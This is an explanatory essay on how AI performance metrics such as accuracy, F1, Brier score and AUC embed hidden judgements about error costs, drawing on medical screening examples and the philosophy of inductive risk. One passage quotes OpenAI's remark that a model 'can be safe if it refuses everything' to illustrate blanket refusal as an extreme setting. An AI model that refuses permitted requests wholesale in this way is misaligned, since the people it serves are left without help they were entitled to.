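# Hidden trade-offs in the performance metrics of deployed AI systems

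## From a model's score to a decision

A performance metric is a number that summarises how well an AI system does its job. Developers use metrics to choose between versions of a model, sellers quote them, and hospitals, police forces and regulators consult them when deciding whether a system should be used. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. An accuracy figure such as 94% depends on decisions about how to treat two different kinds of mistake, whom to test the system on, and what counts as a right answer. Different decisions can produce different figures for the same system, and the figure alone doesn't show which decisions were made.

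The systems discussed here are of two broad kinds. Classifiers sort people or cases, for example by flagging a tumour as likely malignant, a payment as likely fraudulent, or a face as a match for one on a watchlist. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text, and their developers grade them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Classifiers are simpler, and most of the vocabulary used here comes from them.

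### Score, threshold, action

A classifier usually produces a score for each case rather than a yes or no. People often read this score as the probability that the case is positive, meaning that it has whatever the system looks for, even if that is unwelcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as its running example. ADNEX estimates the probability, before an operation, that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant.

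To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone has to pick a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as output 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where s(x) is the score of case x and τ is the threshold. For ADNEX, a 1 means advanced surgery and a 0 means a more conservative operation. The score only estimates whether the tumour is malignant, so either decision can be wrong. If the tumour is benign but the score reaches the threshold, the patient has a bigger operation than she needed, which is a false positive, or false alarm. If the tumour is malignant but the score falls below the threshold, she gets too little surgery, which is a false negative, or missed case. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases and adds false alarms, without changing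 the model.

All this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the women to whom it gives a 10% risk, for example, about one in ten should turn out to have a malignant tumour. Ranking patients correctly is not enough. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the order of the patients unchanged but put even a woman at extremely high risk below any sensible threshold.

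Choosing a threshold for a calibrated score implies a judgment about how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive. Doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX. Of ten women exactly at that threshold, one has cancer, so a surgeon who gives all ten the advanced operation performs nine unnecessary operations and one necessary one. Anyone who thinks 10% is the right threshold therefore judges one missed cancer to be about as bad as nine unnecessary operations. The number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative is called the cost ratio, r. The best threshold for a calibrated score is 1/(1 + r), a rule that Flores and colleagues state in slightly different notation.

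### Ten thousand people, two settings

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a condition and 200 of them have it, so the prevalence (the share of people who have the condition) is 2%. The operator can run the same model at two thresholds. Setting A, the lower one, flags 160 of the 200 and 490 people who do not have the condition. Setting B flags 100 of the 200, with 98 false alarms. The operator could also switch the model off and flag nobody.

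Analysts summarize such results in a confusion matrix, which counts the four possible outcomes, and compute the usual metrics from it. The first four rows below are the confusion matrix, and the rest are calculated from it with standard formulas. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives these formulas and a dozen rarer ones.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nobody |
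|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| False negatives (missed cases) | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 490 | 98 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,310 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Accuracy: right answers / all cases | 94.7% | 98.02% | 98.0% |
| True positive rate: flagged positives / all positives | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| False negative rate: missed positives / all positives | 20% | 50% | 100% |
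| False positive rate: flagged negatives / all negatives | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Precision: real positives / all flagged | 24.6% | 50.5% | undefined |

B has the highest accuracy. Flagging nobody comes second, classifying two fewer people correctly per 10,000, and A is last by more than three percentage points, even though it finds four-fifths of the people the system is meant to find.

The reason lies in how accuracy adds things up. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the formula in terms of prevalence p:

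accuracy = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

At a prevalence of 2%, accuracy gives the true positive rate a weight of 0.02 and the true negative rate a weight of 0.98. B's true positive rate is 30 points lower than A's, which lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points. Its false positive rate is also 4 points lower, which raises its accuracy by 3.92 points. B's accuracy is therefore 3.32 points higher than A's.

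Precision and the two error rates are easy to confuse because all three are percentages about the same flags. The error rates are calculated among people whose true condition is known. The miss rate, for example, is the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), an essay on medical AI, argues that a doctor or patient nearly always needs precision, because they do not yet know whether the patient has the condition. Under setting A, a person who gets a flag has about a one-in-four chance of having the condition, which a reader could not work out from the "80%" and "5%" alone.

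### Pricing the errors

To choose between A and B on their consequences, one has to say how bad a missed case is next to a false alarm. Taking one false alarm as the unit, the total cost of a setting is

cost = r × (missed cases) + (false alarms)

Let r be 10. The weighted error total is then 10 × 40 + 490 = 890 for setting A, 10 × 100 + 98 = 1,098 for B, and 2,000 for flagging nobody. Unlike in the ranking by accuracy, A is now best, and flagging nobody, which had nearly tied for first place, has more than twice A's total.

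A and B come out equal at a ratio in between, where 40r + 490 = 100r + 98, so r = 392/60, or about 6.5. A flags 452 people whom B does not, of whom 60 have the condition and 392 do not, so each extra case A finds comes with about 6.5 extra false alarms. A is the better choice for anyone who thinks missing a case is worse than about 6.5 false alarms; otherwise B is.

An operator who picks the more accurate setting picks B and implicitly sets r = 1 in the cost formula, because accuracy counts every error equally. The totals are then 530 errors for A, 198 for B and 200 for nobody. Flores and colleagues prove that this equivalence between accuracy and equal costs holds in general. They also had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that more than half of the relevant papers at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT,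 reported accuracy. Equal costs are sometimes right, but it is hard to believe they are right that often.

Accuracy can favor the worse classifier even when the condition is not so rare. Lombardo and colleagues give an example in which 20% of cases are positive. Out of 100 cases, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 80% accurate, while one that finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms among the 80 negatives is 65% accurate. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first classifier's errors are equivalent to 180 false alarms and the second's to 75. They add that there is nothing inherently wrong with a classifier that never flags anyone. In the 10,000-person example, flagging nobody is the best option for anyone who puts r below 0.98. It looks absurd only because most people would put r far higher for most conditions.

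The opposite extreme is to flag everyone. That misses no cases but raises 9,800 false alarms, so it beats setting A only when a missed case outweighs more than about 233 false alarms. Some products come close to this. Researchers led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University tested ten skin-cancer apps on photographs from 193 patients. According to Гоменюк (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report for the Russian science outlet N + 1, two of the apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was no higher than 15%, meaning they raised a false alarm on at least 85% of the lesions that were not melanoma. Another app missed all 20 of the melanomas that biopsies had confirmed, a dermatologist told ABC News in *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). A seller could truthfully quote "100% of melanomas detected" for either of the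 first two apps. Language models can go to the same extreme. OpenAI, describing how it trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests, observed that a model "can be safe if it refuses everything".

A single ratio is still a simplification because it treats every missed case as equally bad. Lombardo and colleagues note that in many real uses, how bad an error is depends on which case the system got wrong, and can be hard to estimate. Patients also weigh errors differently, as Flores and colleagues illustrate with men's views on prostate cancer screening. A missed cancer may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. These are reasons to try several values of r, but they don't support r = 1 in particular.

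### When real positives become rarer

Now take setting A to a population where the condition is ten times rarer, with 20 real positives in 10,000. Both error rates stay as they were. The system finds 80% of the 20, which is 16 people, and flags 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499. Precision was 24.6% and is now 16/515, or 3.1%. In symbols,

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. As p shrinks, the false alarms come to swamp everything else. Accuracy, meanwhile, goes up slightly, from 94.7% to 94.97%.

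The choice between the settings also changes. In the new population, A has a lower total cost than B only when the cost ratio exceeds about 66.5, up from 6.5 in the first population. An operator with r = 10 therefore has good reason to run A in the first population and B in the second, even though the model and the cost ratio are the same.

Germany's Robert Koch Institute used rapid tests for SARS-CoV-2 to illustrate how precision depends on prevalence, and Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) repeat its figures in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, precision is 81.6% when one person in ten is infected and 2.0% when five in 10,000 are. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, each stating the prevalence and both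 rates. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also took confidence into account, and in both groups confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The sample was small and the physicians came from only two hospitals, but the paper cites decades of earlier work with the same result, including a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer problem. Publishing the error rates and leaving readers to work out the precision is therefore a poor way to inform them.

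This problem arises whenever a deployed AI system searches for something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It adds in a footnote that, to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives". The number of false positives depends on the detector. At that prevalence, a detector with the error rates of setting A would raise about 42 false alarms for every real case it found.

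Applying the calculation to a different population assumes that the error rates stay the same. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states that, for this to hold, true disease status must be the only thing that affects the test result. Often other factors affect it too. Where a disease is rare, the cases may be milder, or the healthy people may have other complaints that resemble it, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* acknowledges that such population factors can change the error rates in practice. The calculation gives a first estimate for a new population, but fresh data from that population would be better.

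### Choices behind a single figure

A single performance figure can hide at least five choices: how serious each kind of error is, where the threshold is set, which population is used, what counts as a right answer and, if the figure averages several tasks, how much weight each task gets.

Setting the threshold is not purely technical, since experts who share the same evidence put it in different places. For example, doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk of breast cancer exceeds some limit. Flores and colleagues report that the historical limit was 1.66%, that the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and that 2% is also common in the literature. A woman with an estimated risk of 2.5% qualifies under the 1.66% and 2% limits but not under the 3% limit. By the 1/(1 + r) rule, the 1.66% limit corresponds to a cost ratio of about 59 and the 3% limit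 to about 32.

OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations shows that a language model's score also depends on which cases are tested and how a correct answer is defined. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading scored the new GPT-5 at 91% compliant with the behaviour set out in the company's own written guides. OpenAI had deliberately picked conversations likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. When clinicians judged whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

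OpenAI compared its new model with the previous version of GPT-5 on three tests. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other mental health conversations, from 77% to 91% on self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reported the three results separately, so anyone who wants a single figure for the improvement has to weight them. Weighting the tests equally gives a gain of 42 percentage points. Giving self-harm and suicide half the weight and splitting the rest equally gives 35, and counting only self-harm and suicide gives 14.

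## Why tolerating an error is a value judgement

Long before hospitals or police forces had classifiers, philosophers of science were debating whether a scientist can call a claim well enough supported without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Anyone who calls a model accurate enough to use faces the same question.

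### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments. Scientists choose which problems to study, and they are human beings with preferences, but a defender of value-free science can grant both points. The choice of problem comes before the research, and personal bias is a fault that good scientists try to remove. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfectly unbiased scientist would have to make value judgements. The argument runs as follows:

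1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as part of their job, make value judgements.

Rudner's examples come from factory inspection. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

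Under the threshold rule for classifiers, if passing a bad batch is k times as bad as rejecting a good one, an inspector should pass a batch only when the probability that it is good exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 80% for the buckles, with k = 4, and 99.9% for the drug, with k = 999. Whoever set the threshold for a system that outputs "flag" or "don't flag" has also made the judgement Rudner describes, perhaps without noticing. Rudner made a similar point about statistical significance, quoting a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, such as 5%.

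### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act on it.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a pet monkey. Suppose the batch is 99.5% likely to be safe, and the physician requires 99.9% while the veterinarian requires 90%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the physician gets bad advice, but if the scientist rejects it, the monkey goes without a vaccine that was good enough for it. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. If the scientist reports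 the 99.5% probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own standard.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. To determine that the probability is 99.5%, the scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 99.5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for the view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Another difficulty was that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

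Rudner's answer shows that a judgement remains, but not that it is always important. If the true probability could be anywhere between 99.4% and 99.6%, the physician still refuses the batch and the veterinarian still uses it. The judgement matters when the plausible range includes someone's threshold for acting. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that Rudner's critics had a point, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results.

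### Douglas and the rat livers

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scientist can produce the probability without making value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that this is impossible in much research, because scientists run inductive risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

Her main case is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's slides of female rats' livers. A pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists re-read them in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

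A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which puts the public at risk. Calling them all cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry pays for rules that are too strict. Hiding the dose from the pathologists doesn't solve this, because most of the borderline slides came from the two higher doses, so mistakes would not fall evenly across the groups. The pathologists could also recognise livers from those doses by their visible signs of poisoning.

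Interpreting the results raised the same problem. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so a dose with no visible effect might still be harmful. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

Douglas limits the role of values in two ways. They help a scientist decide which mistakes to guard against, but they never count as evidence that a claim is true. They also have no role in that decision when nobody can foresee harm from an error, as in research on the physics of atom beams.

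### What a calibrated probability leaves undecided

For classifiers, Jeffrey's reply becomes a policy of publishing calibrated probabilities and letting each user set a threshold. This has merit because a woman considering tamoxifen, for example, can decide for herself how high a risk of breast cancer justifies taking it. But the developer still has to make several choices that users can't reverse by moving the threshold.

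Labelling is the closest parallel to the rat livers. Suppose a model gives 100 slides the same score, and pathologists agree that 8 show cancer but disagree about 4 others. The calibrated score is 8% if the developer labels the disputed slides harmless and 12% if the developer labels them cancerous. A user who acts on scores of 10% or more would act on none of the slides in the first case and all of them in the second, even though both scores are perfectly calibrated to their labels.

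Calibration also holds only for a particular population. A model might give everyone flagged at setting A a single score that is calibrated in the first screening population. If the condition became ten times rarer, that score would be about eight times too high. Using the model can change the population as well. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses scores to prioritise cases. The scores affect which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, and so how viable the cases become. Jeffrey's scheme does not fit this example, because it treats the probability as settled before anyone acts on it.

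A score can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose 1,000 people, half from each of two groups, all get a score of 20%, but the true rate is 30% in one group and 10% in the other. The score is calibrated overall, because 200 of the 1,000 have the condition. A user with a cost ratio of 6 acts on any score above about 14%, and so acts on everybody. If the lower-risk group had been given the correct score of 10%, the same user would have left that group alone.

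Finally, the developer has to choose which model to release. In this example, two perfectly calibrated models are used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. As before, one false alarm counts as one unit in the totals, and each user is assumed to set the best threshold for their own cost ratio.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 55% for 100 people, 5% for 900 | 20% for 500 people, 0% for 500 |
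| Total cost at r = 3 | 180 | 300 |
| Total cost at r = 15 | 720 | 400 |

Model P is better at picking out a small high-risk group, so it suits users with low cost ratios. Model Q is better at ruling people out, so it suits users with high ones. A developer who releases only one model favours some users' values over others', even without setting a threshold. Ranking the models by a summary score doesn't avoid this, because such scores also depend on cost assumptions.

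### Betz and the hedged claim

A developer could respond by reporting how the results change with each of these choices. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defends this approach for science in general. His motive is democratic, since he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals and experts shouldn't slip their own into the findings. Betz concedes that if scientists had to give plain answers under uncertainty, such as "dioxins cause cancer", the argument from inductive risk would be very strong. But he argues that they can hedge by giving a range, running the analysis under several assumptions, or saying that "if we accept this error rate, we find that...".

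Betz quotes a rejoinder from Douglas's 2009 book that a scientist who reports uncertainty still has to judge that the report is accurate enough. He replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "Africa is larger than Australia", which nobody considers risky to assert. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from poorly understood processes to full probability distributions, and sets out what kind of statement each level supports.

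Classifier results can be stated as hedged claims of the kind Betz recommends, such as "Setting A is better than setting B for anyone whose cost ratio is above about 6.5." The value judgement is in the condition, so an analyst can assert the whole sentence without sharing that judgement. A developer could likewise report one set of results with disputed slides labelled cancerous and another with them labelled harmless.

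This is good advice for reporting, but it has limits. Two labelling rules, three populations, four groups and five thresholds make 120 results, and somebody has to choose which one to report first. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to spell out every uncertainty, and treats value freedom as an ideal to approach. A system in operation also cannot hedge, since a bank's fraud detector must either block a payment or let it through. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, a reply to a different defender of value-free science, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

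### The argument in machine learning

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case about using such proprietary software in sentencing. Biddle argues that these systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them involves trade-offs that reflect values. A false positive may keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and a false negative may mean a new victim. A judge who sees only the score doesn't know how the designers weighed these two errors against each other.

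In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg also credits the philosopher Koray Karaca with connecting machine learning to the debate about values in science. For a binary classifier, which sorts cases into two classes, the connection begins in training. Training is a search for the model with the lowest total penalty for errors, so someone has to decide how much each kind of error adds to the total, because the training data don't contain that information.

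In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the more ambitious claim that a learning algorithm could not be free of values even in principle, even with unbiased data and infallible engineers. Data never settle which general rule to infer from them, so designers need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple models. She thinks nobody can cleanly separate the purely scientific assumptions from the social ones. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, but it led women to take doses that were too high.

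Sterkenburg, in a draft dated December 2025, replies that some of these arguments are "too quick". Machine-learning textbooks give theoretical reasons for preferring one algorithm to another, and a philosopher should examine those reasons before concluding that the preference depends on values. But Sterkenburg also thinks that applying such reasons inevitably involves other values, so the dispute is mostly about how values enter. This dispute matters little for performance metrics. The argument there rests only on the fact that classifiers make two kinds of mistake and somebody has to weigh them, so it holds even if Johnson is wrong that scientific and social assumptions are inseparable.

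Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), researchers in law and computing, reach a similar view in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* They identify four choices in any performance evaluation that are partly technical and partly about values: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. The last choice is Rudner's problem, with "this model is fit to use" as the hypothesis.

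### Value-laden does not mean arbitrary

A metric can rest on value judgements without one figure being as good as another. Even Betz, who wants to keep values out of science, says that people can support value judgements with reasons. When he calls a methodological choice arbitrary, he means only that evidence and logic don't settle it.

Once someone has fixed the cost ratio, the labels and the population, calculating the total cost of a setting is just arithmetic. Evidence also bears on the choice of ratio. Setting r = 1 for ovarian tumours implies that missing a cancer is no worse than one unnecessarily extensive operation, and evidence about survival and surgical complications counts heavily against that. The ratio should also be applied consistently, so a hospital that uses the 10% threshold needs a good explanation if it then chooses between two versions of the model by accuracy, which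 counts every error equally.

People who disagree about values can still agree about the decision. In the screening example, someone with a ratio of 10 and someone with a ratio of 50 both prefer setting A to setting B. Setting A finds 160 of the 200 cases and raises 490 false alarms. If a new model found 170 cases with 400 false alarms, it would be better than A at every positive ratio.

Some disagreements will remain. Two women may know the same facts about tamoxifen and still choose different risk thresholds. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Developers can easily do this for a performance figure by publishing the cost ratio and the error counts with it. A reader who disagrees with the ratio can then substitute another and recalculate the result.

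## The error costs assumed by common performance scores

A developer who publishes one summary score, with no cost ratio or error counts, still makes an assumption about how bad each kind of error is, and that assumption depends on the score. Models P and Q from earlier are both perfectly calibrated and are used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. P assigns a probability of 55% to 100 people and 5% to the other 900. Q assigns 20% to 500 people and 0% to the other 500.

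| Score | What it measures | Model P | Model Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at a 50% threshold | Share of right answers | 91% | 90% | P |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between probability and outcome (lower is better) | 0.0675 | 0.0800 | P |
| Log loss | Mean of −ln(probability given to what happened) (lower is better) | 0.247 | 0.250 | P |
| F1, at its best threshold | Harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | 0.55 | 0.33 | P |
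| AUC | Chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, ties counting half | 0.75 | 0.78 | Q |

P does better on four scores and Q on one, but which has the lower total cost depends on the cost ratio: P does at a ratio of 3, and Q does at a ratio of 15. One needs to know which cost ratios a score is based on before deciding whether to rely on it.

### Regret

Flores and colleagues compare scores by means of regret, the cost of a model's errors per case, measured against perfect prediction, which costs nothing. They write the cost of a false alarm as c and the cost of a missed case as 1 − c, where c lies between 0 and 1:

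regret = [c × (false alarms) + (1 − c) × (missed cases)] / (all cases)

The cost ratio r is then (1 − c)/c, so the best threshold for a calibrated score, 1/(1 + r), equals c. A user with a cost setting of 25% therefore considers one missed case as bad as three false alarms and flags anyone with a score of 25% or more.

At that setting P flags its 100 high scorers, with 45 false alarms and 45 missed cases, so its regret is 0.045. Q gives nobody a score as high as 25%, so it misses all 100 cases and has a regret of 0.075. At a ratio of 15, P's regret is still 0.045 and Q's falls to 0.025. Each regret is the total cost given earlier, divided by 1 + r and by the number of people. Dividing by 1 + r makes the two error costs add up to 1 at every setting, which keeps the largest ratios from dominating an average over many settings. This scale is a convention, and averages on another scale could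 rank the models differently.

### Accuracy, Brier score and log loss

Accuracy depends on regret at a single cost setting, c = 50%, where both errors are equally bad:

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (regret at c = 50%)

For P this gives 1 − 2 × 0.045, or 91%. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) gives a second interpretation of accuracy. Suppose the threshold is fixed and users' cost settings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average setting is then 50%, so the average loss again depends only on accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a sensible score for a system with a fixed threshold and users who disagree about which error is worse, but not for a hospital whose doctors all think a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

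The Brier score averages regret evenly over all cost settings, on the assumption that each user sets the threshold equal to their own c. One person is enough to show why. Suppose someone without the condition has a score of 30%. Every user with a setting of 30% or below flags this person and pays c for the false alarm, while everybody else pays nothing. Averaged over all settings from 0 to 1, the cost is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. If the same person did have the condition, users with settings above 30% would miss the case and pay 1 − c, which averages 0.7²/2, or 0.245. Doubling these figures gives 0.09 and 0.49, the squared errors that go into the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret. (Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state the theorem but include it in their proof. It makes no difference to rankings.)

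An even spread over c puts half of the weight on cost ratios below 1, meaning on users who think a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Ratios from 1 to 10 get 41%, ratios from 10 to 100 get 8%, and higher ratios get 1%. The range between the tamoxifen limits of 1.66% and 3% gets only 1.3%. A cancer model's Brier score therefore mostly reflects decisions that no cancer doctor would make. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism, which medical statisticians made in 2017, and propose a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range.

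A raw Brier score can also make a model look better than it is. In the screening population with a prevalence of 2%, a model that assigns everyone a probability of 2% scores 0.0196. This is close to the perfect score of zero, even though the model uses no information about any individual. Flores and colleagues suggest comparing the score with this baseline, which is p(1 − p) for a prevalence of p. For P and Q the baseline is 0.09, so P removes 25% of the average regret and Q removes 11%.

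Log loss is also an average of regret, but with a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which is about 25 times as large at c = 1% as at c = 50%. Cost ratios from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and from 100 to 1,000 therefore get equal total weight. Q has lower regret than P only when r is above about 7.9. That range gets 11% of the weight in the Brier score and far more in log loss, which is why P and Q nearly tie on log loss.

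The extra weight means that log loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Q gives 500 people a probability of zero. If one of them turned out to have the condition, Q's Brier score would rise by 0.001, but its log loss would become infinite. Such a heavy penalty is reasonable if a missed case could be catastrophic, but excessive if the worst result is a spam message in someone's inbox.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This is a good reason to use them for judging probabilities, but the weight they give to different error costs may not suit a particular decision.

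### F1

People often turn to F1 when positives are rare, because true negatives do not enter into it:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the screening example, setting A has an F1 of 320/850, or 0.38, and setting B has 200/398, or 0.50. Flagging nobody gives zero, a clear improvement on accuracy, by which it nearly tied for first place. But F1 still puts B ahead of A, which is the wrong order for anyone with a cost ratio above about 6.5.

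F1 penalises a missed case more than a false alarm, even though FN and FP enter its formula identically. Maximising F1 means minimising the number of errors per true positive, (FP + FN)/TP, rather than the total number of errors. Finding one more case lowers FN and also raises TP, so it improves the score more than avoiding one false alarm, which only lowers FP. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, by Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, includes the algebra that leads to this ratio but states the common view that F1 treats both errors equally.

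The relative error costs that F1 assumes depend on the model. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number of real positives. Flagging one more person, with probability s of being positive, adds 2s to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is larger than the current F1. Flagging people from the highest score down therefore raises F1 until s falls to half the current F1.

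A best F1 of 0.4 implies a threshold of 0.2, and so a cost ratio of 4. In general, the ratio is 2/F1 − 1. It equals 1 for a perfect model, 1.5 for a model with a best F1 of 0.8, and 19 for one with a best F1 of 0.1. A developer who tunes P and Q by F1 uses a ratio of about 2.6 for P and 5 for Q, even though the people, the disease and the harm of a missed case are the same for both models.

Lipton and colleagues show that if an uninformative model gives everybody the same score, F1 is highest when the user flags everyone. Among 10,000 people with a prevalence of 2%, this produces 9,800 false alarms, an F1 of 0.04 and an implied ratio of 50 false alarms to one missed case. The problem can stay hidden when a developer averages F1 over many categories. Their case study examined a system that assigns biomedical articles to 26,853 subject headings. If the system loses the information it needs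 to recognise a rare heading, assigning that heading often maximises the average.

The threshold also depends on which other cases are in the batch. In another of their examples, a case with a 10% probability is flagged if it has the highest score in its batch. If the same case is in a batch with a large number of cases at 50%, the best F1 becomes about 0.67, the threshold rises to a third, and the case is not flagged. This may be acceptable for search results, but a patient would find it odd that being flagged depended on other patients' probabilities.

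Other combinations of precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate) have the same problem. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the best threshold for a score based on their product. This threshold is half the precision at that threshold, so it also varies with the model. Marwah and colleagues instead put an explicit cost ratio into a formula built from precision and recall. On five cybersecurity datasets, choosing thresholds by this formula cut costs by an average of 49% compared with choosing them by F1. Some saving was to be expected, since they measured success by the same costs that their formula minimises, but its size suggests that F1's implied ratio can be far from the one a user wants.

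### Crossing curves

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows every trade-off a model offers between the false positive rate, on the horizontal axis, and the true positive rate, on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nobody is flagged, and climbs to the top right as the user lowers the threshold and flags more people. Settings A and B of the screening model are two points on the same ROC curve.

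P's curve rises steeply to a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 55%, then climbs slowly to the top right corner. Q's curve rises less steeply at first but reaches a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate of 44%. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 30%. P finds more cases than Q at the same false positive rate to the left of the crossing, and Q finds more to the right. The area under Q's curve is larger, 0.78 against 0.75.

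Now suppose the user has a cost ratio of 3, and so a threshold of 25%. Q, the model with the higher AUC, is useless here because it flags nobody. P has the lower total cost for ratios between about 0.8 and 7.9. Below 0.8 both models flag nobody. Above 7.9 Q is better, so a buyer who chose by AUC would get the better model only if missed cases were more than about 7.9 times as bad as false alarms.

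Costs cannot change the ranking of two models if one model's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere. For any threshold on the lower model, the upper model has one with the same false positive rate and a higher true positive rate. The upper model is therefore better at every positive cost ratio and every prevalence, provided the error rates stay the same. AUC also ranks the two models correctly, and nobody needs to agree on values to choose between them. However, the upper model is guaranteed to be better only when each model is used at its best threshold, because a ROC curve depends on how a model ranks cases and not on whether its probabilities are calibrated.

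Such dominance seems to be uncommon. David Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier that dominated the rest. He would expect this because developers usually improve a model in small steps, so they compare similar models, whose curves are likely to cross somewhere.

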